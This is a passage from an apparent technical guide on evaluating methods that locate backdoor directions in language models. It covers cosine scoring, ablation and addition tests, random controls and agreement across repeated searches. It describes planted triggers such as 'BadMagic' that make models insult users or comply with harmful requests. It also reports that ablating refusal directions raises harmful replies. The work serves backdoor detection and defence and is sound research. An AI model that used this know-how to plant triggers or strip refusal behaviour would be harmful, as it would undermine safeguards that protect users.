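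Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this movement was smaller than the one caused by replacing the steering vector with a random vector of the same length. Geometry explains most of that difference. Adding an orthogonal vector of equal length moves the activation by that length, while swapping the steering vector for an orthogonal one moves it by √2 times that length. If every direction mattered equally, the ratio of the two effects would be about 1/√2, or 0.71. The ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama, so geometry may not explain all of the difference for Llama.

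Also, every direction probably has some effect on the model's output. A model has far more output scores than activation dimensions, so the shape of J doesn't force it to have a null space (the vectors n for which Jn = 0). J also changes from prompt to prompt, and a vector would have to satisfy Jn = 0 on every one. The paper estimates the null space from how activations vary over 200 prompts, which can show variation along at most 199 axes. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so at least 95% of the space would look empty whatever the later layers did. The paper acknowledges that it didn't check whether this empty region matches the null space of J.

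An approximate version is much more plausible. In an informal test on GPT-2, random directions changed the output much less than random directions drawn to match the variation in real activations. So a candidate direction can probably contain a sizeable component that has little effect on the output, and its cosine with the trigger's direction will then understate how good it is. The evaluator has to measure that component's effect.

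### Alternative triggers

A low cosine can also result from using the known trigger's direction as the reference, because a model may have other routes to the same backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tested this on image classifiers. Two defences lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of the original triggers to between 8% and 21% on a ten-class dataset, where chance is 10%. The paper then altered each image slightly, optimising the change both to produce the attacker's class and to move the activation along the known trigger's direction. These alternative triggers succeeded on 63% to 87% of images in the defended models.

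Each alternative was made for a single image, so an attacker couldn't reuse it as a trigger. The paper also didn't run the same attack on clean models, where small optimised changes can often force a chosen class too, so some of the 63% to 87% may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

The alternatives were also steered along the reference direction, so we can't tell from them whether other routes would normally share it. Karayalçin and colleagues' unsteered image changes are more informative because they aligned with the reference direction for the subtle triggers but hardly at all for the patch triggers. A search that found changes like those for the patch triggers would score close to zero.

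Language models also respond to inputs other than the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* tested fragments of triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests, using 50 prompts for each:

| Input | Llama 2: harmful replies | Qwen 2.5: harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (the planted trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
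| gic | 32% | 6% |

The comparison lacks a rate for prompts without a trigger. Fine-tuning may have weakened Llama's refusals generally, in which case "gic" might have no effect. The evidence is clearer for the Latin trigger that switches a model to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that the three words worked 98.9% of the time in their planted order, at least 96% in four other orders, and 69.8% when fully reversed. The signal disappeared when the individual tokens were scrambled.

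Bouger and colleagues' unlearning results showed that removing one route doesn't always leave the others intact, so an evaluator has to test on each model whether the other routes still work.

A reference direction computed from one trigger is best treated as one sample of the ways to activate the backdoor. Before scoring a search, the evaluator can look for variants of the trigger that also work, such as fragments and reorderings, and compute a trigger contrast for each. A single reference is enough if the contrasts nearly coincide at the chosen layer; otherwise, the evaluator should report the candidate's cosine with each one. Taking the highest cosine gives the candidate several chances to match, so each random direction in the baseline must also be scored by its highest cosine with the same references.

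Iwahana and colleagues found that the cosines between different triggers' contrasts varied a lot in the early layers, then rose in the middle ones. Scoring against one trigger's direction is therefore most likely to mislead in the early layers, before the directions for different triggers become more similar.

### Comparing effects at a later layer

In all these cases, the evaluator can let the model process both directions and compare the results. This requires a later layer, chosen in advance, and a set of clean prompts not used to compute the reference:

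1. Run the prompts unchanged, and record the activations at the later layer and the next-token probabilities.
2. Run them again with the reference direction b added at its own layer, scaled to the length of the trigger contrast. Subtract the unchanged activations at the later layer to get the change Δ_b.
3. Do the same with the candidate v, scaled to the same length, to get Δ_v.
4. For each prompt, compute the cosine between Δ_b and Δ_v and the ratio of their lengths.
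5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random directions and with ordinary differences between clean prompts, to get a chance level.

The subtraction matters because activations on the same prompt are similar whatever the evaluator adds, so comparing them directly would make almost any candidate look good. Using the same length for both directions also matters. At the original's length of 7, the shortened code vectors would have failed this test. An evaluator can repeat the test at two and three times the length and report how much extra length the candidate needs, instead of just calling it equivalent.

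For the output, a useful measure is the KL divergence between the probabilities under b and under v, divided by the divergence between those under b and those of the unchanged model. A ratio of 0 means that the candidate reproduces the reference's effect, and a ratio of 1 means that it comes no closer to that effect than the unchanged model does. Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiment lacks this comparison with the unchanged model.

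For example, suppose the model's probability of starting the insult is 1% on clean prompts and 90% when the evaluator adds b. If we count only whether the insult starts, a candidate that raises the probability to 80% has a divergence of 0.037 from the reference. The unchanged model has a divergence of 3.82, so the ratio is about 0.01. A candidate that raises the probability to only 5% has a ratio of 0.62.

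This comparison works only if adding b sets off the backdoor. If it doesn't, the evaluator can ablate b and v on triggered prompts and compare the resulting changes instead.

Similar outputs alone don't show that a direction is correct, because an ordinary direction may also produce the planted behaviour when the model can already do it. In the French example, the last layer's MLP does most of the conversion of the trigger's hidden signal into French words. Adding an ordinary French direction could give almost the same next-token probabilities without involving the backdoor. A comparison at a middle layer would be more likely to reveal the difference, though *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that the natural French direction is poorly defined at many of those layers.

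Comparing directions too late in the network causes a similar problem, because any two directions that lead to the same words will tend to converge by the last layers. Iwahana and colleagues note that similar replies may account for some of the similarity they found between triggers. A candidate that has a low cosine with the reference but similar effects therefore still has to pass the ablation test. If the candidate is only an ordinary direction for the same behaviour, the trigger may keep working after the candidate is removed.

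## Measuring how much of the backdoor ablation removes

A candidate's similarity to the reference direction does not reliably show whether it controls the backdoor, so the evaluator ablates the candidate and measures how often the trigger still works. The score, called the removed share, is the drop in attack success rate (ASR) divided by the largest possible drop, which is the original ASR minus the unedited model's accidental trigger rate (ATR).

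When Kim and colleagues removed only the backdoor direction from their Gemma insult model, the ASR fell from 100% to 5.5%. This is a drop of 94.5 out of a possible 97.5 points, so the removed share is 0.97. Given the confidence interval around the 5.5%, the share could be between 0.93 and 0.99.

The evaluator should also divide the candidate's removed share by the reference's. A candidate that lowers the ASR to 22% removes 0.83 times as much of the backdoor as the reference does. The ATR cancels out, so the ratio is the candidate's fall in ASR divided by the reference's (78 / 94.5). The ratio is not very informative when the reference removes little of the backdoor. A ratio well above 1 suggests that either the reference is poor or ablating the candidate damages the model.

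### Choices that change the score

Ablating the same direction can remove very different shares of the backdoor depending on how the evaluator does it, so a score needs a description of the ablation.

The choice of layers matters because later layers can write a direction back after an earlier ablation. For this reason, Jalal-Kamali took a direction from layer 40 of Llama 3.3 70B but removed it at all 80 layers. A search that returns one direction should be compared with a single reference direction removed at the same layers. Using a separate reference direction for every layer would put the search at a disadvantage even if it had found the right direction.

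Token positions matter for a similar reason. In one test, Kim and colleagues ablated a direction only at the last prompt token and in the reply. Later layers could still read it from the earlier prompt tokens, where a trigger such as BadMagic would usually be.

A weight edit is equivalent to ablating activations everywhere only if it covers every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the token embeddings, as Arditi and colleagues' edit did. Kim and colleagues edited layers 12 to 34, so anything the earlier layers wrote along the direction remained. Gemma also rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which can reintroduce a component that the weight edit removed.

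The evaluator should test every direction on the same held-out triggered prompts and can then compare results prompt by prompt with McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts whose outcome changed. In one of Jalal-Kamali's ablations, 18 requests switched from a clarifying question to an answer and none switched the other way. If both kinds of switch were equally likely, all 18 would switch the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁸, or about 0.000008.

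Finally, the evaluator should report the scoring rule and the maximum reply length. Kim and colleagues count a reply as a planted refusal if it contains "sorry" or "will not", among other phrases, so a helpful reply explaining that something will not work would also count. Gibberish looks like a removed backdoor if attack success means producing a fixed phrase, but like a working one if it means any failure to refuse, as in Iwahana and colleagues' study. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, found that two standard safety judges score collapsed text in opposite directions, which can create a spurious effect of 46 percentage points.

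### Predicting the effect from the cosine

Simple geometry gives a first guess at how much a candidate should remove. Suppose the trigger shifts activations by a distance s along the reference direction b, and the candidate v has a cosine of c with b. Ablating v leaves

sb − (sb·v)v = s(b − cv)

The component of the remaining shift along b is s(b·b − c(v·b)) = s(1 − c²). Its full length is s√(1 − c²), which is larger because part of the shift is now perpendicular to b.

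| Cosine with the reference | Shift left along b | Length of the remaining shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 14% |

If v has a cosine of 0.7 with the trigger's shift, ablating v leaves about half of the shift's squared length in place. Ablating v again at later layers removes only what those layers newly add along v, because what remains of the original shift is already orthogonal to v.

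The ASR may not fall in proportion to the shift, because a reply either contains the insult or doesn't. Suppose the insult appears whenever at least a fraction t of the shift remains. Ablation then stops it only if 1 − c² is less than t, so c must exceed √(1 − t). The candidate needs a cosine above 0.71 if t is 0.5, and above 0.95 if t is 0.1. With t at 0.5, candidates with cosines of 0.70 and 0.72 would get removed shares of 0 and 1. Real prompts will have different thresholds, which makes the change less abrupt.

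A strong backdoor may still fire when only a small part of the trigger's shift remains. In Kim and colleagues' Gemma insult model, the shift is 39 standard deviations, and ablating a candidate with a cosine of 0.9 would leave 19% of it, or more than 7 standard deviations. If that is enough to set off the insult, the candidate would have a removed share of 0 despite being nearly correct. When the backdoor's output is a fixed phrase, the evaluator can get a finer measure from the phrase's log-probability on triggered prompts, which may fall well before the ASR does.

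A candidate with a low cosine can also remove everything. Suppose the later layers that produce the backdoor behaviour respond only to the component along some direction w. The trigger gives them a signal of s(b·w), and ablating v leaves this fraction of it:

1 − (b·v)(v·w) / (b·w)

If w is the reference direction, this is 1 − c² again. But if w is the candidate, the fraction is 0, whatever its cosine with the reference. A candidate with a cosine of 0.3 could stop the backdoor completely while leaving 91% of the shift along b, because later layers don't use the shift that remains.

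### Size-matched random controls

Ablating a direction might stop the backdoor simply by disturbing the model that much, whatever the direction. Ablating a random direction usually disturbs the model too little to be a good control for this. In 2,560 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 2% of the activation's length, and its component along a direction that the model uses may be far larger.

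Jalal-Kamali's random control has this weakness. The random direction had the same length as the real one, but ablating it may not have removed the same amount. The random ablation changed the text of 42 of 50 replies in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, with almost no effect on the number of clarifying questions. So rewording alone doesn't stop the behaviour, but a larger random change might.

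A size-matched random control subtracts the same amount as the real ablation, but along a random direction u at right angles to v:

h′ = h − (h·v)u

Both edits move the activation by the same distance, |h·v|. Kim and colleagues used this control when they ablated the main refusal direction at one middle layer of their insult models. They tested each model on 128 harmful prompts that it had previously refused, and got these refusal rates:

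| Model | No ablation | Refusal direction ablated | Three random controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 95.3% | 48.4% | 72.7%, 85.9%, 92.2% |
| Qwen | 96.1% | 69.5% | 86.7%, 82.8%, 85.2% |

Ablating the refusal direction lowered refusals more than any control did, but the controls also lowered them substantially. On Gemma, the controls lowered refusals by 12 points on average, a quarter of the refusal direction's 47. On Qwen, they lowered them by 11 points, about 40% of the refusal direction's 27. Someone who compared the ablated model only with the unedited one would have attributed the whole drop to the refusal direction.

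The paper has no such control for the backdoor direction, and its only random comparison for that direction was in the translation into words. It therefore doesn't estimate how much a random change of the same size would remove, compared with the 0.97 share that was removed. The size of the change probably doesn't explain most of that share, because removing the direction from the last prompt token left Gemma's ASR at 100%, but that edit may have been smaller.

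*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes random controls on backdoors. The models it tests caption images and answer questions about them, and the trigger makes the models write "you have been hacked lol". The search for directions to remove doesn't need the trigger. It compares the suspect model's weight changes with those from a brief fine-tuning run on clean data and selects the directions that the clean run lacks. Removing these directions lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% for all six attacks.

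Removing the same number of random directions left average ASRs of 37% to 71%. Individual results ranged from 0% to 100%, so a single random control could have made random removal look either fully effective or useless. The random directions came from the same ten-dimensional subspace as the real ones and usually overlapped with them, which may be why some worked so well. Both kinds are directions in a weight update, not in the residual stream. For one attack, a visible patch, the two removals were well matched in size, each taking out about 3.5% of the update's squared size. Removing the real directions left an ASR of 0%, while removing random ones left an average of 71%.

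The effects of control directions also vary in another study. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tests whether models can recognise when an attacker wrote the start of their reply. On four models, removing the refusal direction weakened this ability more than removing any of ten random directions. On a fifth, Qwen3-14B, removing a random direction had about as much effect.

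With n control directions, an arbitrary direction has a 1 in n + 1 chance of beating them all. That chance is 25% with three controls and 5% with 19. Some of the controls should point along ordinary differences between clean prompts, because later layers may hardly respond to a random direction. The evaluator can report how much of the backdoor ablating the candidate removes, next to the average and maximum for the controls.

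### Telling removal from damage

Ablation can damage a model without reducing its output to gibberish. Yang and colleagues removed the directions that most resembled clean fine-tuning, which should have been the wrong ones. The ASR still fell to 0% for two of the six attacks, but the models' caption scores dropped from 121 to 110 and from 127 to 116. Removing the right directions also brought the ASR to 0% for these two attacks, but gave caption scores of 126 and 125, so the ASR alone would not have distinguished the right directions from the wrong ones.

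Repetitive text is easy to detect automatically. Dang and Ngo count a reply as collapsed if it is at least 200 bytes long and a standard compression program shrinks it to less than a fifth of its length. When they ablated the refusal direction after the last layer of Gemma-2-9B, half the replies collapsed.

They trace this to an overlap between the direction and the ordinary mean. Ablation after the last layer amounts to changing each token's score by a fixed, token-specific amount multiplied by the cosine between the activation and the direction. If the direction overlaps the ordinary mean, this cosine is far from zero even on harmless prompts, so ablation changes ordinary text as well.

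Removing the direction's overlap with the mean before ablating cut the collapse rate from 50% to 1%. On Llama-3.2-3B, it raised compliance with harmful requests, the aim of the ablation, from 10% to 57%, and reduced the share of changed harmless answers from 44% to 26%. The correction is nearly the same as step 6 of Kim and colleagues' recipe and needs only clean prompts, so the evaluator can apply it to candidates too. Otherwise, a good candidate might score below the reference only because it still overlaps the mean. The evidence comes from the last layer, where the effect has an exact formula, so it is worth scoring candidates both with and without the correction.

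Fluent replies can still be worse replies. Kim and colleagues measure three further side effects:

- **KL divergence on clean prompts**, averaged over each reply and then over 200 prompts.
- **Capability**, which is the relative loss on five standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.
- **Safety**, which is the change in the rate of harmful responses to 749 harmful prompts.

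On the Gemma insult model, they compared removing the backdoor direction alone with their full method, which protects four refusal directions:

| Measure | Backdoor direction alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| ASR after the edit | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| KL divergence per token | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Capability loss | 0.26% | 0.21% |
| Rise in harmful responses | 14.0 points | 5.8 points |

Removing the direction alone raised harmful responses from 47.5% to about 61.5%, even though the KL divergence was small and capability barely changed. The KL divergence did not reflect this increase because it was measured on ordinary prompts, which rarely call for a refusal. Ablation therefore needs a safety test even when the KL divergence is tiny.

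The ablated direction is the reference, and it overlaps with refusal, so the 14-point rise doesn't make the direction wrong. A candidate's side effects should be compared with the reference's under the same ablation. If a candidate removes as much of the backdoor as the reference but reduces capability much more, it probably works partly by damaging the model.

For triggered prompts, Kim and colleagues define the goal as answering as if the trigger were absent. An evaluator could test this directly by taking the unedited model's reply to the plain prompt and measuring the KL divergence on that reply between the unedited model given the plain prompt and the ablated model given the triggered one. Their own figure for triggered prompts compares the two models on the backdoored reply. It measures how far the edit moved the model away from the insult, but not whether the new answer is good.

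### Adding the direction to clean prompts

The converse test is to add the candidate direction, scaled to the length of the trigger contrast, to the model's activations on clean prompts and count how often the behaviour appears. Subtracting the ATR from this rate and dividing by ASR − ATR puts the result on the same scale as the removed share. Arditi and colleagues used both tests to choose their refusal direction, and also checked that it changed little else.

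Kim and colleagues ran the addition test for refusal but not for the backdoor direction. Adding the refusal direction to Gemma raised refusals from 1.6% to 34.4% on harmful prompts that the model had previously answered, while random directions of the same size raised them to 5.5–9.4%. The best evidence for backdoors comes from Karayalçin and colleagues' image classifiers. Adding the backdoor direction to all tokens of clean images made the classifiers assign 93.7% of them to the attacker's class, compared with 67.6% when it was added only to the summary token. As with subtraction, the test may appear to fail only because the evaluator changed too few tokens.

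Testing several strengths is more informative than testing one. Jalal-Kamali added the direction for clarifying questions at strengths from −12 to +12, in a layer where activations have a typical length of 12.1:

| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

A steady rise like this is hard to explain by disruption. A single result at a very high strength would be less convincing. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), random directions had no effect at moderate strengths, but one of three partly broke down the model's refusals at a strength well above the length of the activations. Random directions can also have effects at lower strengths, as in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), where adding one lowered the rate of the story events under study by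 7 to 8 points. The real direction still moved that rate by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one, so the control changed the size of the estimate but not the conclusion.

A candidate can pass either test without the other:

| Ablation stops the backdoor | Addition causes the behaviour | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The candidate carries the backdoor, or the planted behaviour in general |
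| Yes | No | The backdoor also needs something else, or ablation damaged the model's ability to give the reply |
| No | Yes | The candidate causes the behaviour by another route, or a backup keeps the backdoor working |
| No | No | The candidate is wrong, or the edits were too weak or in the wrong place |

Yang and colleagues found that removing the suspicious weight directions eliminated the backdoor, but a model that kept only those directions from its fine-tuning had a low ASR. The backdoor therefore also relied on ordinary fine-tuned directions. The sentiment direction described in the introduction is the opposite case, since adding it worked but subtracting it barely did.

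Passing both tests doesn't show that a candidate is specific to the backdoor. Ablating a direction for rude language in general might stop the insult, and adding that direction might cause it. Karayalçin and colleagues raise a similar possibility for image classifiers, where subtracting the direction in late layers might prevent the model from ever choosing the attacker's class.

The evaluator can check this by ablating the candidate and asking the model, without the trigger, to write a line of dialogue in which someone says "You are stupid!" If the model can't write the line, the ablation has removed its ability to write the insult, and the link from the trigger may be intact. If it writes the line but no longer insults users who type BadMagic, the candidate is more likely to be part of the backdoor. For the classifiers, the equivalent check is to measure accuracy on clean images that belong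 to the attacker's class.

### Compensation by other parts of the model

A low removed share can also understate how much the ablated component matters in the intact model, because the rest of the model may compensate for the ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when a language model is recalling facts, knocking out one attention layer increases the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation for individual attention heads in several models, though it was imperfect and noisy, and the amount varied from head to head.

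In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already active. In the intact model, they counteract the main signal. When ablation weakens that signal, they counteract it less, which looks like a repair.

They tested this on four models that had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution was close to a straight line:

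contribution = own part + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal has its normal value and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. A negative γ means the direction opposes the signal, which was true of 52 of the 68. A backup that switched on only after the signal was lost would have bent the line.

The experiment also suggests a better way to ablate. Setting a component to zero is not the same as removing the trigger's effect. In the three-number example, the component along (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 7.2 on triggered prompts and 2.2 on ordinary ones. Ablation sets it to 0, which overshoots the ordinary level by 44% of the trigger's shift, so later layers may be responding to the overshoot. A graded ablation avoids this:

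h′ = h − k(h·v − a)v

Here a is the average component along v on clean prompts. With k = 0 nothing changes, and with k = 1 the component becomes a. The evaluator can run k = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and plot both the ASR and the log-probability of the planted reply. A sudden drop in ASR with a smooth fall in log-probability suggests a threshold. If both level off well above their values on clean prompts, either the backdoor also works through another route or the candidate covers only part of the signal.

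The evaluator can tell these apart by ablating the candidate at only one layer and again tracking the component along the reference direction at later layers. If the gap in this component between triggered and clean prompts shrinks and then grows back, later layers are rebuilding the signal from somewhere else. Ablating the candidate at every layer should then give a much higher removed share than ablating it at one.

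Another check is to ablate two candidates separately and then together. If each lowers the log-probability only slightly but the pair lowers it by far more than the sum, each candidate probably compensates when the other is removed. ASR is a poor measure here because its threshold can produce the same pattern without any compensation. Two edits that each remove 30% of the shift might leave ASR unchanged when applied separately but stop the backdoor when applied together.

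None of these three studies examined backdoors, and Ahmad and colleagues measured a verdict at a single token, so compensation could work differently over a whole planted reply. Compensation can't have restored much of the backdoor in Kim and colleagues' Gemma insult model, where the backdoor almost disappeared. These checks are most useful when a candidate has a high cosine with the reference but ablating it removes only a small share of the backdoor.

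## Checking agreement across seeds, prompts and layers

A candidate that passes the ablation test may still have been found by luck, so the evaluator should repeat the search and check whether it returns the same direction. The meaning of a match depends on what changed between the repeats, and papers use the word "seed" for several different changes. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, seeds are separate training runs of the same backdoor, which guard against a result that holds for only one model. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, use seeds for repeated fits to one unchanged model. Venkatesh and Kurapath's ten seeds are ten random vectors that they added to a single steering vector. They computed the steering vector only once, so these seeds don't test whether computing it again would give the same direction.

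### Three kinds of repeat

| Repeat | What stays fixed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the search | The model and the prompts | Whether the direction depends on the random starting point |
| Resample the prompts | The model and the search settings | Whether it depends on the particular prompts |
| Retrain the backdoored model | The base model, the training data and the search | Whether it depends on one training run |

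Restarting the search is the easiest check, but it tests nothing if the search has no random element. Anthropic's yes-or-no contrast always returns the same direction from the same questions, so a cosine of 1 between two runs is guaranteed. Testing such a search requires new questions or a new model. A search that optimises a vector needs a new random starting vector for each run, because runs that start close together may also end close together.

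Retraining raises a further problem, because a cosine between directions from two models is meaningful only if the models share a coordinate system. Two light fine-tunes of the same base model more or less share one, but separately pretrained models don't. For example, Kim and colleagues' Gemma and Qwen models both have 2,560 numbers in each activation, so an evaluator could compute a cosine between a Gemma direction and a Qwen direction. The result would be meaningless, because the 500th number in one model has nothing to do with the 500th in the other. For separately pretrained models, the evaluator can compare only scores, such as each candidate's removed share and its cosine with its own model's reference direction.

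The backdoor's direction may change each time the same base model is retrained. The evaluator should therefore compute a reference direction for each retrained model and take the cosines between these references. If the cosines are only 0.6, even a perfect search would find directions with cosines of only 0.6 between them.

### Directions in separately trained models

Most measurements of this kind come from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who computed a difference-of-means direction in each of several such models. The cosines between different models' directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. One model's direction also removed 90% and 78% of the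 misalignment in models trained with other data and other methods. All of these models were fine-tunes of one released checkpoint, so the result doesn't extend to other base models.

The agreement doesn't extend to all training data either. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct with a wider range of data. Models trained on advice or general chat had similar directions. Their cosines with the directions from models trained on code were low at every layer and sometimes negative. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own direction made misalignment rarer, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model made it more common. An evaluator testing the search should therefore retrain on the same data. Otherwise, low agreement may only mean that the two models misbehave in different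 ways.

Retraining a model with a new seed sometimes fails to reproduce the behaviour. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tried to produce emergent misalignment in 12 open models with several random seeds, and only two showed it consistently. A planted backdoor should be more reliable because the training examples contain the bad behaviour, but each retrained model still has to pass the entry checks on its attack success rate (ASR) and accidental trigger rate (ATR).

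The two directions also have to come from the same source, either weights or activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a cosine of 0.04 between the difference-of-means direction, which is computed from activations, and the direction in which a rank-one adapter writes to the residual stream, which is taken from weights. A direction found from weights could therefore be nearly orthogonal to one found from activations, even if both searches had found something real.

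Evaluators can also compare which parts of a model produce a behaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads by their contribution to the misalignment direction in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Three of the top five heads were the same in every fine-tune. The same head could still have different effects in different fine-tunes, so the paper tests the heads' effects on behaviour separately.

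### Matching the directions from two runs

Many searches return a list of candidates in no fixed order, and some return them with arbitrary signs. The evaluator has to deal with both before computing agreement:

1. **Use the same layer and token positions** in both runs.
2. **Align the signs**, using absolute cosines for ablation and signed ones for addition, as in comparisons with the reference.
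3. **Match the candidates** so that the total of the matched cosines is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing two lists, does this.
4. **Report every pairwise cosine**, or at least the median and the lowest.

Matching each candidate in turn to its nearest remaining partner can miss the best overall pairing. Suppose a₁ has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with b₁ and b₂, and a₂ has cosines of 0.8 and 0.1. Pairing a₁ with b₁ first leaves a₂ with b₂, for an average of 0.5. Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives an average of 0.8.

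An average over runs can also mislead. Suppose five restarts split into a group of three and a group of two, with cosines of 0.9 within each group and 0 between them. The search has found two stable directions, and the evaluator should score both, but the average over the ten pairs is only 0.36, which suggests mediocre stability.

For sets of k directions, individual matching can also be too strict. Let the columns of U be k directions of length one at right angles to each other that span the first run's set, and let V be the same for the second run. The subspace overlap is

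‖UᵀV‖²_F / k

where the squared Frobenius norm ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squares of all the entries. Each entry of UᵀV is the cosine between one direction from each run. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and 0 if every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. For random subspaces it averages k/d, because each of the k² squared cosines averages 1/d.

For example, suppose one run returns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another returns (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The best matching gives absolute cosines of 0.8, but the overlap is (0.36 + 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.36) / 2 = 1 because both pairs span the same plane. If the second run returned (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the overlap would be 0.5, which is below the chance level of 2/3 for two directions in three dimensions. For four directions in 2,560 dimensions, the chance level is 0.0016. Chance levels for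 both overlap and cosines are higher when activations vary mainly along a few axes.

The runs may also return different numbers of directions. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits a steering vector into several component vectors. With another random seed, the components stood for broadly similar concepts, such as hacking, explosives and misinformation, but there was a different number of them and they divided the concepts more or less finely. When the numbers of directions differ, the evaluator can divide by the smaller number, and the chance level is then the larger number divided by d.

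Some searches force each new vector to be at right angles to those already found, as in the experiment that produced hundreds of code-writing vectors. The cosines between vectors from such a run are zero by construction. If the first vector is the backdoor direction, the search can't return it again, so the lack of a second match in that run is not evidence against it. The evaluator has to check for agreement using a fresh run that isn't constrained by the first run's vectors. The backdoor direction might come first in one run and ninth in another, so the evaluator should compare every vector in one run with every vector in the other, not just those at the same position.

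### Measured agreement between repeated fits

Ahtesham and Zhong provide a good example of the whole procedure. They trained sets of 256 directions to capture changes in a sentence's meaning but not in its wording. They did this five times on each of seven models, which gave ten pairs of runs per model, and matched the directions with the Hungarian algorithm. The ranges below are across the seven models:

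| Comparison | Average matched cosine | Subspace similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained sets | 0.66–0.77 | 0.81–0.89 |
| A trained set and the shared starting point | 0.29–0.34 | 0.62–0.74 |
| A trained set and random directions | 0.045–0.065 | 0.21–0.31 |

The subspaces agreed more closely than the individual directions did. Between 24% and 47% of the matched directions had cosines above 0.9, so some were recovered almost exactly while others varied a lot.

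All five runs on a model began from the same directions, the main axes of variation in the data. The runs' subspaces had a similarity of 0.62 to 0.74 with that starting point, which suggests that much of the subspace they share came from it. The cosines between individual directions and the starting point were much lower, so less of the agreement between individual directions came from it. Ahtesham and Zhong acknowledge that they haven't shown that runs from independent starting points would agree.

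The random comparison also shows what matching does to the chance level. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine between two random directions is 0.016, but the average after matching was 0.045, because the algorithm picks the best partners out of 256. A random baseline therefore has to go through the same matching as the candidates. (Their subspace measure averages the cosines between the subspaces instead of the squares, which is why its chance level is 0.21 in Llama and not 256/4,096, or 0.06.)

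### Changing the prompts

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how much a difference-of-means vector depends on the prompts. He used activations from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each set, he computed a vector from 500 pairs of contrasting activations, then recomputed it from random subsets of those pairs, 25 times for each subset size. With 100 pairs, the average cosine with the 500-pair vector was above 0.9 for most of the sets, and with 150 it was above 0.95.

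These figures overstate the agreement between independent samples, because every subset is part of the 500 pairs it is compared with. Let S be the squared length of the true contrast and σ² the squared noise in one pair. The expected cosine between a subset of n pairs and all N pairs is about

√((S + σ²/N) / (S + σ²/n))

A cosine of 0.9 with n = 100 and N = 500 implies that σ² is about 31 times S. Two separate sets of 100 pairs would then have a cosine of S / (S + σ²/100), which is only about 0.76. Evaluators should therefore compare searches on prompt sets that don't overlap, as in the split-half test of the reference.

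Changing the type of prompt had a much larger effect. Braun tried seven types, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples and the answer. For the same behaviour, the cosines between vectors from different types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, partly because he recorded activations at the answer when the prompt included one, and otherwise just before the answer would begin. Yet no type steered the model clearly better than the others, even on the six behaviours that were easiest to steer. On individual questions, though, the effects of some types were negatively correlated with those of others, so the vectors weren't interchangeable.

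Braun's results are mixed on whether agreement predicts success. Across the 36 behaviours, steering worked better where the individual pairs pointed in similar directions. But adding an instruction to the prompts, without the answer, made the vectors much more stable (above 0.95 with only ten pairs for most behaviours) and didn't improve steering. One likely reason is that every pair then contains the same contrast between two instructions, so the vector partly represents their wording. A search that uses one fixed template could look stable for the same reason, so the evaluator should vary the template as well as the questions.

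Agreement between repeated searches is also hard to interpret without a baseline. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed emotion directions in a speech model from five speakers and again from five others. The two directions for anger had a cosine of 0.65, but anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60, so anger's lead over the nearest other emotion was only 0.05. For sadness, the lead was 0.58. The emotions with small leads were also the ones that steering failed to produce reliably. The equivalent check for a backdoor search is to search for an unrelated behaviour on the second set of prompts. If the candidate agrees with that result almost as well as with its own repeat, the shared direction probably comes from the search method.

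### Agreement between layers

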